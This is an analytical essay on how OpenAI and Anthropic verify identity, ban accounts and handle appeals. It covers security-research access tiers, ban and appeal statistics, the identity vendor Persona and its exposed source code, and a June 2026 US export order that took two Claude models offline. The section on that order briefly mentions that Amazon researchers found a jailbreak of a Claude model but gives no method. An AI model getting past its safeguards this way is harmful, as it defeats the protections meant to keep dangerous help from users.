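On 21 October 2026, a security researcher using the name log4j published an analysis of the software on their own 2025 Samsung television. Two days later, OpenAI closed the researcher's account for "cyber abuse". According to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report, the account held about $500 in credit. The researcher denied using OpenAI's models to look for malicious vulnerabilities or write exploits, and attributed the ban to reverse engineering (taking a product apart to work out how it functions).

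Other Codex users had similar trouble. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports of bans to 12 October. The reports followed a trend of using AI to take control of household gadgets, for example by removing advertisements from a television or reviving a device its manufacturer had abandoned.

OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni responded publicly on 26 October. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) quotes him as saying that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that reverse engineering with Codex was not prohibited and that OpenAI was fixing the problem. On 3 November, 11 days after the ban, log4j posted an email in which OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it.

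The email did not mention reverse engineering, so the researcher's explanation remains an inference, though a good one given the timing and Gogineni's comments. It is unclear whether log4j belonged to TAC, which covers reverse engineering for authorised defensive work. Membership might have made the ban less likely, but an identity check can't help a monitoring system determine whether a piece of software belongs to the user's television or someone else's.

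Koebler reports that people doing this work are moving to models they run on their own computers, where OpenAI can't monitor what they do. If OpenAI's filters drive away mainly honest hobbyists, the company loses customers without making any attack harder.

### What open-source maintainers are offered

OpenAI has a separate programme, Codex for Open Source, for the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software. It provides free security scanning and had reached more than 1,000 projects by April 2026. Selected maintainers of critical projects can also get credits for Codex and the API, and conditional access to Codex Security, which looks for vulnerabilities, tests them in isolation and proposes fixes for a person to review. OpenAI says Codex Security has helped fix more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities across all its users.

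OpenAI has also committed $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits among the first recipients. Their work may benefit maintainers, but a volunteer without a security record would have trouble qualifying for the credits.

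Free scanning is a useful fallback for a maintainer who can't or won't join TAC, because the tool can find a flaw without giving the maintainer a less restricted model. It is less useful when someone reports a flaw and the maintainer needs an exploit to test the repair. An individual maintainer needs a paid plan, an ID and a hardware key for that, like any other TAC applicant. OpenAI has announced no alternative for maintainers who work under a pseudonym.

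### Admissions, refusals and appeals

In April 2026, OpenAI said it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasts this with Anthropic, which was giving about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in this field.

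OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals, but its later announcements don't say how many it admitted. Two days after announcing the expansion, it named 17 companies that had signed up. Eight were banks or investment firms, and the rest were mostly technology and security companies. We can learn little from this list about independent researchers, who have the most to lose when an individual check goes wrong.

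OpenAI also publishes no figures for how many applicants it refuses, how many of those later get in or how long they wait. The blog post about Codex mentions waits of several weeks, but not how common they are. Even an exact membership count would reveal little about false lockouts without the number of applicants. If TAC had 5,000 individual members, they could be almost everyone who applied or one applicant in ten.

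OpenAI tells some refused applicants that they can't appeal, so a low number of successful appeals wouldn't necessarily mean that it made few mistakes. The most informative figure would come from having people re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those of applicants who never complained. OpenAI could do the same with flagged Codex requests and report what share came from ordinary work.

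## Anthropic: identity checks, account bans and appeals on Claude

Anthropic publishes more than OpenAI does about mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million Claude accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These totals allow a rough estimate of how often Anthropic bans the wrong person, but they include bans of every kind, and Anthropic doesn't separate out those caused by the identity check it introduced in April 2026.

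### Who has to show an ID

At the launch in April, Anthropic said it was introducing the check for "a few use cases" but didn't list them. It estimated the process would take under five minutes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. A spokesperson quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) referred to a small number of cases where a user's activity suggested fraud or abuse. But Anthropic's help page also mentions routine checks and checks for access to certain capabilities, so a user who gets the prompt may have done nothing suspicious.

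Anthropic does not accept digital IDs, so a driver who keeps a licence on a phone needs the plastic card. The company's instructions at first covered only individuals, and it later added the check for businesses.

Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect on 8 July. It applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to business accounts, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. Anthropic may ask users on these plans to confirm their age or identity, and may collect a template of their facial geometry. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* points out that the policy doesn't define the "certain circumstances" in which Anthropic will ask for a document.

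Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar replied on X that the change applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. A spokesperson would not tell TechCrunch (2026) how many people that was. TechCrunch put Claude's monthly users in the tens of millions, so even 1% would be well over 100,000 people.

Shihipar described the change as an update to the appeals process, which suggests that a flagged user can keep the account by showing an ID. This makes sense when Anthropic suspects that the user is a child, because a passport gives a date of birth, but an ID does much less to resolve a suspicion of fraud or hacking.

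### After a failed check or a ban

Users who run out of attempts at the identity check can write to Anthropic, but banned users must use a separate appeal form, which works only while they are logged in to the banned account. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual and sets no deadline for a decision. Users can still be banned after passing the check, and Anthropic refers them to the same form.

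Banned users can still log in to delete their account or export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Most people can therefore probably save their old conversations, but they can't continue them with any Claude model, including the weaker ones. If Anthropic has put a whole organisation on hold, members whose own accounts are in good standing can click "Request a review" when they log in.

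### Applying for Claude Mythos 5.2

People who want to use Anthropic's strongest model for security or biology have to prove their identity and then meet further conditions. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available. Fable's safeguards send many cybersecurity and biology requests to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

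Security workers apply through the Cyber Verification Program. It originally reduced the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos. In October 2026 Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
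|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

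An independent researcher can therefore get Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, whereas OpenAI offers reduced safeguards on GPT-6 Astra only to organisations. The researcher needs a paid plan, a physical ID and a description of the work.

Red Team Access is much easier for established firms to get. A testing company can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. Without either, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive-security certificates, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A freelance tester can't apply as an individual, however good their record. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

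A refusal is less final than it can be at OpenAI. Applicants can try again after seven days, and an organisation that asks for Red Team Access may get Defense Access in the meantime. Some refusals will probably come from clerical mistakes. Anthropic treats a person's Claude account and developer account as separate organisations, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. Applicants can't edit an application after submitting it, so someone who chooses "business" instead of "individual" by mistake may have to wait a week to reapply.

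Approved organisations can also lose access by accident. If a Red Team organisation exceeds its limit of 75 users in a developer account, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login and stop accepting long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model.

Anthropic's test results give some idea of what unverified users miss. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, while Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Unverified users get Opus with its safeguards on, so they lose more than eight points wherever those safeguards block their requests. Outside security and biology, they lose almost nothing, because Fable is the same model as Mythos.

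Biologists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. When the first participants joined, only US organisations could use the previous version, Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic was working with the government to admit others, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*.

### What open-source maintainers are offered

Maintainers can apply for Defense Access as individuals, which should let them use Mythos to confirm that a reported flaw is real. Anthropic also offers them six free months of Claude Ultra, one of its paid plans. According to *Thank you for everything you ship*, a maintainer can qualify with 200,000 monthly downloads or with 100 other packages that depend on their work. Willison (2026) reported in *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* that the original offer set a higher bar of 5,000 stars on GitHub, a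 code-hosting site, or a million monthly downloads from npm, a library of JavaScript packages. Maintainers of less popular software that other projects rely on can still ask Anthropic to consider them.

Applicants for the free subscription sign in with a GitHub account at least two years old instead of showing a passport, and Anthropic examines their public work. This is easier for someone who works under a pseudonym, although Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* lets the company ask for more proof and publish recipients' names. The subscription doesn't relax Claude's safeguards, so a maintainer whose security work Claude blocks still has to show an ID.

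Anthropic will accept up to 10,000 people and allows no appeal. It doesn't notify the applicants it turns down, so they can't tell a refusal from a slow review.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million in credits for groups that find and repair flaws in open-source software, starting with a few large grants. A volunteer maintainer could receive a patch from one of these groups without proving anything to Anthropic. The company has also promised to prioritise maintainers of critical projects as it expands Project Glasswing, which gives Mythos to organisations that protect important software.

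### Bans after a successful identity check

In late October 2026, Claude users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had banned them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) collected the complaints, and Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) added the case of a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. It bans people for creating accounts from unsupported locations, which may explain some of the cases, but not the one in New Zealand.

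Anthropic's rules on supported regions cover who owns a company as well as where a user is. An updated version took effect on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. China is unsupported, and Anthropic also excludes foreign companies controlled from there. Some Chinese passport holders reported losing their accounts after verification, but others could still use Claude, so Anthropic presumably considers more than the passport.

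A passport is poor evidence of where its holder lives, and a recent emigrant may have no local ID. Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm who people are, but on the same help page it cites legal and safety obligations, which could include enforcing its regional rules. Someone with a foreign passport therefore can't tell from the page whether uploading it will count against them.

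### Locked-out companies and suspected minors

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that an email accused Belo of breaking the usage policy but did not identify the violation. The only way to appeal was a Google form. In posts quoted by NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation*, Belo executive Patricio Molina wrote that employees lost their past conversations and the connections between Claude and their other software.

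Molina complained on X, and Belo's access returned after 15 hours. The suspension was apparently a false positive, probably from an automated system, and there is no sign that an identity check was involved. As with several of Microsoft's reinstatements, it is unclear whether the public complaint led to the reinstatement.

In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an anonymous Hacker News user, alpinisme, tells a similar story about an agricultural technology company with about 70 Claude users. According to the post, each employee received an email that looked like notice of a personal ban, and alpinisme searched their own recent activity for a cause before colleagues compared notes. More than a day later, the company was still waiting for an answer. Nobody has confirmed this story, so it is weaker evidence than Belo's.

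Age checks also lock people out of Claude, because Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. In December 2025 it announced that it would flag users who seemed younger and deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*.

In *Help with age verification*, a discussion on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, Seamus (2026) describes losing access this way in May 2026. Anthropic asked for either a face scan or an ID. The scan never recognised Seamus's face, and Seamus was still getting an ID. Seamus reported getting back in six months later, after photographing a state ID with Yoti, an identity app, though limited sight made it a struggle to line up the card.

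Seamus doesn't give an age, so Anthropic may have been right in May to suspect a minor. But an adult with the same eyesight and no ID would have had the same trouble with the scan. I have found no well-documented case of Anthropic banning a confirmed adult as a suspected minor.

Adults can also lose access through the app store. New laws in some US states require app stores to share users' ages with developers, and the Claude app blocks anyone the store lists as under 18, as Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains. An adult could be blocked because an old Apple account has the wrong date of birth.

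### Four half-years of bans

Anthropic has published its totals for bans and appeals every six months since the second half of 2024. The percentages in the table are calculated from those totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned share of appeals | Overturned share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
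| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The number of bans Anthropic (2026) reported for early 2026 was nearly eight times the previous total. The reporting rules may have changed somewhat over the two years. Anthropic (2025) described the bans for late 2024 as enforcement of its Usage Policy, and Anthropic (2025) did the same six months later. For late 2025, Anthropic (2026) also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. That broader wording predates the 2026 jump, so it can't explain the increase.

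Many of the banned accounts probably never belonged to ordinary users. Anthropic says that competitors trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts, and people who resell access to Claude need a steady supply of them too. A single operation could produce thousands of justified bans.

Appeals as a share of bans hardly changed, but they should have fallen if fake accounts explained the whole increase and their owners rarely appealed. The success rate of appeals more than tripled. At the previous rate, Anthropic would have overturned about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000.

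The higher success rate of appeals could mean that Anthropic has started making more mistakes or that its reviewers have become more willing to admit them. The mix of cases may also have changed. An adult mistaken for a child can prove their age with an ID, but someone accused of misuse has no comparable document. If Anthropic counts deactivations for age as bans, they could have raised the success rate, but it publishes no breakdown by reason.

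When Anthropic launched the ID check, the research company Forrester predicted in *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* that Anthropic would have trouble defending the fairness of its appeals process for large numbers of users. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken more than 60 full-time reviewers, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to decide appeals quickly or automatically.

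### How many of the bans were mistakes?

The 42,000 overturned bans are the errors that Anthropic has acknowledged. They make up 0.37% of all bans, but this share doesn't measure the error rate because nobody appealed 11 million of them. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, about 1.2 million bans, or 10.6%, would have been wrong.

The people who appealed probably weren't typical of everyone who was banned. A person who has lost months of work has a good reason to appeal, while a spammer with a thousand accounts can open another. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly, there were 42,000 wrongful bans to 356,000 justified ones among the people who appealed. If wrongly banned users are *k* times as likely to appeal as rightly banned ones, dividing that ratio by *k* gives the ratio among all bans.

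| Likelihood that a wrongly banned user appeals, compared with a rightly banned one | Estimated wrongful bans |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.2 million |
| 5 times as high | 260,000 |
| 10 times as high | 130,000 |
| 32 times as high | 42,000 |

The last row is the lower limit, which assumes that every wrongly banned user appealed. That is hard to believe, because someone with a free account may switch to a competitor's chatbot rather than fill in a form, and some people won't know that they can appeal.

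Wrongly rejected appeals push the estimate in the third row up. If reviewers wrongly rejected one in ten of the 356,000 unsuccessful appeals, they missed almost as many errors as they corrected, and the estimate would double to about 270,000. Some of the 356,000 may still have been waiting for a decision when Anthropic compiled the figures, since it admits that replies are slow.

The true number could exceed 1.2 million if rule-breakers appeal more readily than honest users, as a reseller whose income depends on the accounts might. I think this is less likely, and guess that the number is in the low hundreds of thousands. That guess depends almost entirely on *k*, which nobody outside Anthropic can measure.

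Anthropic could estimate fairly cheaply how many of its bans are mistaken by having independent reviewers re-examine 2,000 randomly chosen bans, including those that nobody appealed. The reviewers should find about 210 mistakes if the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, but only about 23 if wrongly banned users were ten times as likely to appeal as correctly banned ones. Reporting paid accounts separately would help to exclude mass-produced accounts.

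Outsiders could learn little about the identity check even from that sample, because the check may be responsible for only a tiny share of the bans. To assess it, they would need Anthropic to publish how many people it asked for an ID, how many never passed, and how many passed but still lost their accounts.

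## Persona: one verification company behind two laboratories

OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both send people to Persona to prove their identity. Someone whose passport Persona's software can't read may therefore have trouble at both companies.

Persona's work for OpenAI began with checking names against sanctions lists. In its customer story about OpenAI, Persona reports that it screens millions of people a month this way, over 99% of them automatically. Most never notice, because OpenAI considered it excessive to ask everyone for an ID. OpenAI later added the document and selfie checks that Anthropic also uses. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, OpenAI also uses Persona for age checks in Italy.

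The two laboratories are also potential suppliers to Persona, which lists both among the outside companies that may process its customers' data for "data extraction and analysis". The listing applies only to some of Persona's services, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models read Claude users' passports.

### Who decides

Persona builds the camera and scanning steps, runs the checks and reports the result. According to Persona's *What the business decides about your verification*, the business that requested the check chooses almost everything else, including which documents and countries it accepts, how many attempts people get and when the link expires.

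OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse driving licences stored on a phone. OpenAI accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which Anthropic doesn't list, so an immigrant with an expired passport might pass OpenAI's check but not Anthropic's.

Persona's *Your identity matters. So does your privacy* explains that the company returns a status such as "verified" or "not verified", with supporting information. The laboratory then makes its own decision, which is how OpenAI could refuse a customer whose ID Persona had confirmed.

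This division of work can leave a refused person with nobody to ask. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that Persona's support team told them to contact OpenAI, whose support chat had not replied for days. Persona tells users that it "cannot approve, re-run, or override" a business's decision. It also says that the business can make exceptions and often will. OpenAI, however, doesn't allow manual overrides. If Persona's software misreads a valid ID card, support staff at both companies may be unable to correct the mistake. Anthropic's staff can at least open the record on Persona's platform when they review an appeal.

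### What Persona stores and who can demand it

Anthropic is the "data controller" for its checks, which means it decides how Persona may use the data and how long to keep it. Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic says it doesn't copy them to its own systems.

Besides pictures, Persona can collect device identifiers, approximate location and information from mobile operators, credit bureaus and government registries, according to its *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026). What it collects about a particular person depends on the check and the country, and the laboratories' help pages don't give a full list.

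Under the policy, Persona destroys its scans of a person's facial geometry when the check ends or within three years of their last interaction with Persona, depending on the instructions of the business requesting the check. Read literally, the policy would let a later check for an unrelated business restart the three years. The policy sets no such limit for the ID photograph, but Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, says that three years is the maximum for all data and that OpenAI's limit is one year. Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy gives no retention period for IDs, selfies or face templates, according to CyberInsider.

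A government could demand user data from either Persona or Anthropic. Persona's policy allows it to disclose face scans in response to a warrant or subpoena. Anthropic gives governments user information only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, and it generally tells the user. Under Persona's policy, US residents also give up the right to join a class action against the company, so people harmed by the same breach would each have to bring their own case.

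### The February 2026 source-code exposure

On 16 February 2026 three security researchers, writing as vmfunc, MDLcsgo and DziurwaF, reported that Persona had left readable source code on a public server, under a web address meant for government work. Websites send browsers compressed code that is hard for people to read, but this server also held source maps, files that developers use to turn the compressed code back into the original.

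The researchers found 2,456 files that revealed what Persona's software could do. According to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), it could perform 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists and politicians' photographs and searching for bad press in 14 categories. The code also let operators file reports of suspicious activity with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. Separately, public records of website certificates showed that Persona had run a service called "openai-watchlistdb" since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI announced ID checks for developers.

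The researchers used these findings to draw conclusions about ChatGPT's users. DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* quotes their warning that Persona was comparing users' selfies with a database of politicians, and attributes to them the claim that Persona sent users' information directly to government agencies. But the code showed only what Persona's software could do, not which functions OpenAI had switched on.

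Persona took the server offline 24 minutes after its security team heard about the post, according to the company's *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026). Harris, Persona's director of security, accepted that the files should not have been public and blamed an unclear policy. He said the server was a test system with no customer data, separate from the one that Persona had put through a government security assessment. Anyone who used Persona's website already received the same code in compressed form.

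Song wrote to vmfunc within a day, and *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc, 2026) reproduces their emails. According to Song, the OpenAI service checks only a person's name, birth date and country against public sanctions and warning lists. He said it stores nothing and contains no code for analysing faces, and that Persona sends no OpenAI data to FinCEN. Banks use the reporting function with their own credentials.

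Song was describing the sanctions service, not the document and selfie check, which requires Persona to analyse faces. He said OpenAI doesn't use Persona to screen for politicians, but he didn't list the checks that run when a developer uploads a passport. Persona later told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks. OpenAI did not immediately respond to DL News.

Both sides agree that Persona exposed the code and that the functions exist. The certificate records confirm the age of the OpenAI service, and Persona's marketing confirms the sanctions screening. Outsiders can't check Song's statements about what the service stores or where the data goes, and vmfunc lists them as unverified. The published evidence doesn't establish that Persona was reporting OpenAI's users to the government, and vmfunc describes that idea as a conspiracy theory that spread after the first article.

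Persona left nine of the researchers' 18 questions unanswered. One was how often its liveness check wrongly labels someone "High Risk" and recommends rejecting them, the figure most relevant to false lockouts.

### The Discord leak

The exposed Persona files contained no IDs, but in 2025 hackers obtained IDs belonging to users of Discord, a chat service. Gioino (2026) reports in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that the breach affected more than 70,000 people, all of whom had complied with Discord's age checks. Discord attributed the breach to 5CA, an outside contractor, and said it affected only people who had communicated with its support or safety teams.

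Some of these people were presumably trying to correct a mistaken age decision. If so, the first check's error meant they had to expose their documents to more people. Someone has to look at the evidence in an appeal, but it is safer if reviewers can view an ID without downloading it, as Anthropic says its staff do.

People who refused to send Discord an ID had no ID image there for thieves to steal. Those who complied can replace a passport, usually for a fee, but they can't change their face or date of birth, and a new passport doesn't erase the stolen image. A criminal could use that image to make a forgery and pass another company's identity check. Because of OpenAI's one-account rule, a victim might then find that an impostor had already used their identity there.

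### When both laboratories refuse the same person

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each refuse 3% of honest applicants. If their errors were independent, Anthropic would refuse 3% of the people OpenAI had refused, so both would refuse 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, of all honest applicants. If they used the same check and it always failed the same people, both would refuse the same 3%.

The real overlap probably lies between these extremes. If *c* is the chance that the second laboratory refuses an honest person whom the first has refused, the share refused by both is 0.03 × *c*. The table shows the results for 100,000 honest people who apply to both.

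| Chance that the second laboratory also refuses | Refused by both | Refused by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (independent errors) | 90 | 5,910 |
| 20% | 600 | 5,400 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 3,000 | 3,000 |

A shared check doesn't increase the number of people either laboratory refuses, and it reduces the number refused by at least one of them. But it means more people are refused by both. A security researcher whom only OpenAI refuses can still apply to Anthropic for a comparable model, while someone refused by both has to find a third developer or use a less capable model.

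A cracked passport or a poor phone camera is likely to cause trouble at both laboratories. Their different settings and separate decisions about accounts should reduce the overlap. For instance, OpenAI may refuse a customer because of an unusual billing history that Anthropic can't see. Neither company publishes the figures needed to estimate *c*.

Persona's Song told vmfunc that more than 99% of matches against sanctions lists and lists of politically exposed people are false. Twenty watchlist entries cause over 40% of the false matches across all Persona's customers, and the same person is often wrongly matched at every organisation they try to join. These figures come from the vendor, and a false match doesn't always mean a lockout, because a business can review it. OpenAI reduced its matches by more than 40% by adjusting the rules, so a name that is flagged at one business may pass at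 another. Switching vendors might help less, because an honest person who shares a name with someone on a sanctions list will share it whichever company does the screening.

### The case for one specialised vendor

A verification company that works for many businesses can notice fraud that each of them would miss. If a forger uses the same face with ten names at ten companies, only their shared vendor could see the repetition. Persona's policy lets it use face scans to detect and investigate fraud, but doesn't specify how far it compares people across the businesses it serves. Such comparisons could also spread mistakes, because someone wrongly linked to a forger might fail checks at several businesses.

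Using one vendor also means that fewer companies hold IDs. Someone who verifies with both laboratories leaves their passport image with one vendor instead of two. But a single breach could expose customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and many other businesses. Deleting images sooner would reduce that risk without requiring another vendor. Persona already deletes data from age checks immediately by default.

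According to Persona's customer story, OpenAI tested several vendors and found Persona's name matching the best. The story is marketing, but it quotes OpenAI's product lead by name. The GSA study found large differences between vendors, so a laboratory that chose a much worse one just to be different could easily lock out more people than it helped.

### Making the errors less alike

A laboratory could keep Persona and send people who fail to another vendor. OpenAI has some experience with this, since its *What happens after I submit my ID for age verification* describes checks through Stripe, a payments company. Like allowing repeated attempts at one check, adding a second vendor would let in more attackers as well as more honest people. If the vendors' errors were independent and each check stopped 60% of attackers, 64% of attackers would get past at least one, compared with 40% with a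 single check. The second vendor may also have just as much trouble with a cracked passport.

In-person checks would make the errors less alike, because a clerk can tilt a card out of the glare, compare a face without relying on a phone camera and ask for another document. This would help people with limited sight, such as Seamus, but not people without valid ID, and those far from an office would have to travel. An attacker with a forged passport would have to bring it to a counter, which is riskier than trying again from home.

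National digital identity schemes avoid the photographs. The government has already checked who the person is, and the person logs in to prove it. These schemes leave out some people, including some recent immigrants, so they would work better as an extra option than as a replacement for passports. OpenAI and Anthropic would first have to drop their rules against digital IDs.

Sometimes a laboratory needs only one fact about a user, such as whether they are over 18. A digital credential can prove that fact without revealing the user's name or address. Persona offers a limited version called Checkpoint, which confirms a fact to the business without passing on the user's full identity. This protects privacy, but it doesn't make the two laboratories' errors more independent if Persona still does the underlying check. A credential from a bank or employer that already knows the person would rely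 on different evidence.

Other companies are developing credentials that people can reuse. *Proof’s VDC launch brings together banking regulation, reusable identity and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes one that lets consumers verify once and use the result at participating organisations. People who pass don't have to risk failing again at each new service, but those who can't get the credential will need another way to get access.

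Proof of age alone wouldn't give a laboratory the accountability it wants for security work, because the laboratory couldn't recognise a banned user who came back. A credential could solve this by including a code unique to each person at each laboratory. Anthropic could then refuse a banned person without knowing their name, and OpenAI would see a different code for that person.

The most practical change would be to keep Persona for the first attempt and offer an in-person check to people who fail. In the example above, only 3% of honest applicants would have to show their documents to a second organisation, and most applicants would still finish in a few minutes.

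## The June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

In June 2026, the US government first made nationality a condition of access to two Claude models. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. People whom Anthropic turns away can usually still try OpenAI, but that was little help in the last five days of June, when the government was restricting both companies' newest models.

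### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The general public could use Fable, while Anthropic gave Mythos, which had looser safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. The later 5.2 versions differed in the same way.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed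 at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

### The wording and its legal basis

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

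Anthropic described the order as a ban on foreign nationals, but the legal term "foreign person" is narrower. The law firm WSGR explains that US export rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum like citizens. A Brazilian engineer in Texas with a green card could therefore have used Fable, but a Brazilian colleague on a temporary work visa could not. The rules count releasing controlled technology to that colleague as exporting it to Brazil, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Because the order also covered destinations, it may have applied to an American using Fable on holiday in France.

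Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, and is meant to keep products from the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had regularly sent such notices, known as "is informed" letters, to companies selling chip technology to China, but had never used one against foreigners of every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the order unprecedented.

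The weakest part of the legal case is the claim that using a model amounts to exporting it. A user gets answers but never receives the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access isn't an export just because a competitor could train its own model on the answers. It points out that the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

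In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. He suggests that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves count as controlled technology, which would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

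### What a nationality check would have needed

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Most users had given Anthropic an email address and, if they paid, a card number. A card shows where someone banks, and an internet connection shows roughly where they are unless they use a VPN, but neither shows citizenship or immigration status.

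Anthropic's ordinary identity check was two months old at the time and covered few users. For many of them, it could not have shown whether the order barred them, because it accepts driving licences, which US states also issue to foreigners on temporary visas. A US passport would show that the holder was not barred, but many Americans don't have one, and a birth certificate has no photograph to compare with a selfie. A foreign passport doesn't show that the holder is barred, because they may have a green card. Anthropic would have had to start accepting immigration papers and find a way to confirm that they were genuine and still valid.

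Business accounts would have been harder to check. Anthropic knows which company pays for an account, but it would have needed proof of status from every employee who used it. Some customers' programs send requests through the API with no person logged in, and some customers reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. A customer might have built a product that passed Fable's answers to its own users. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, those users could come under the licence requirement too.

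Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider controls for establishing users' nationality. But an employer that cut off everyone with a foreign passport could be accused of discrimination. WSGR describes a Justice Department complaint accusing SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum because it mistakenly believed export rules required it to.

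Even a working check would have shut out many eligible people. If 10 million people in the United States had taken a check that wrongly refused 3% of them, 300,000 would have lost access to Fable. Anthropic risked prosecution for admitting foreigners but faced no comparable penalty for excluding Americans. When a government restricts access before anyone can check who is eligible, and punishes only wrongful admissions, a company's safest response is to admit nobody.

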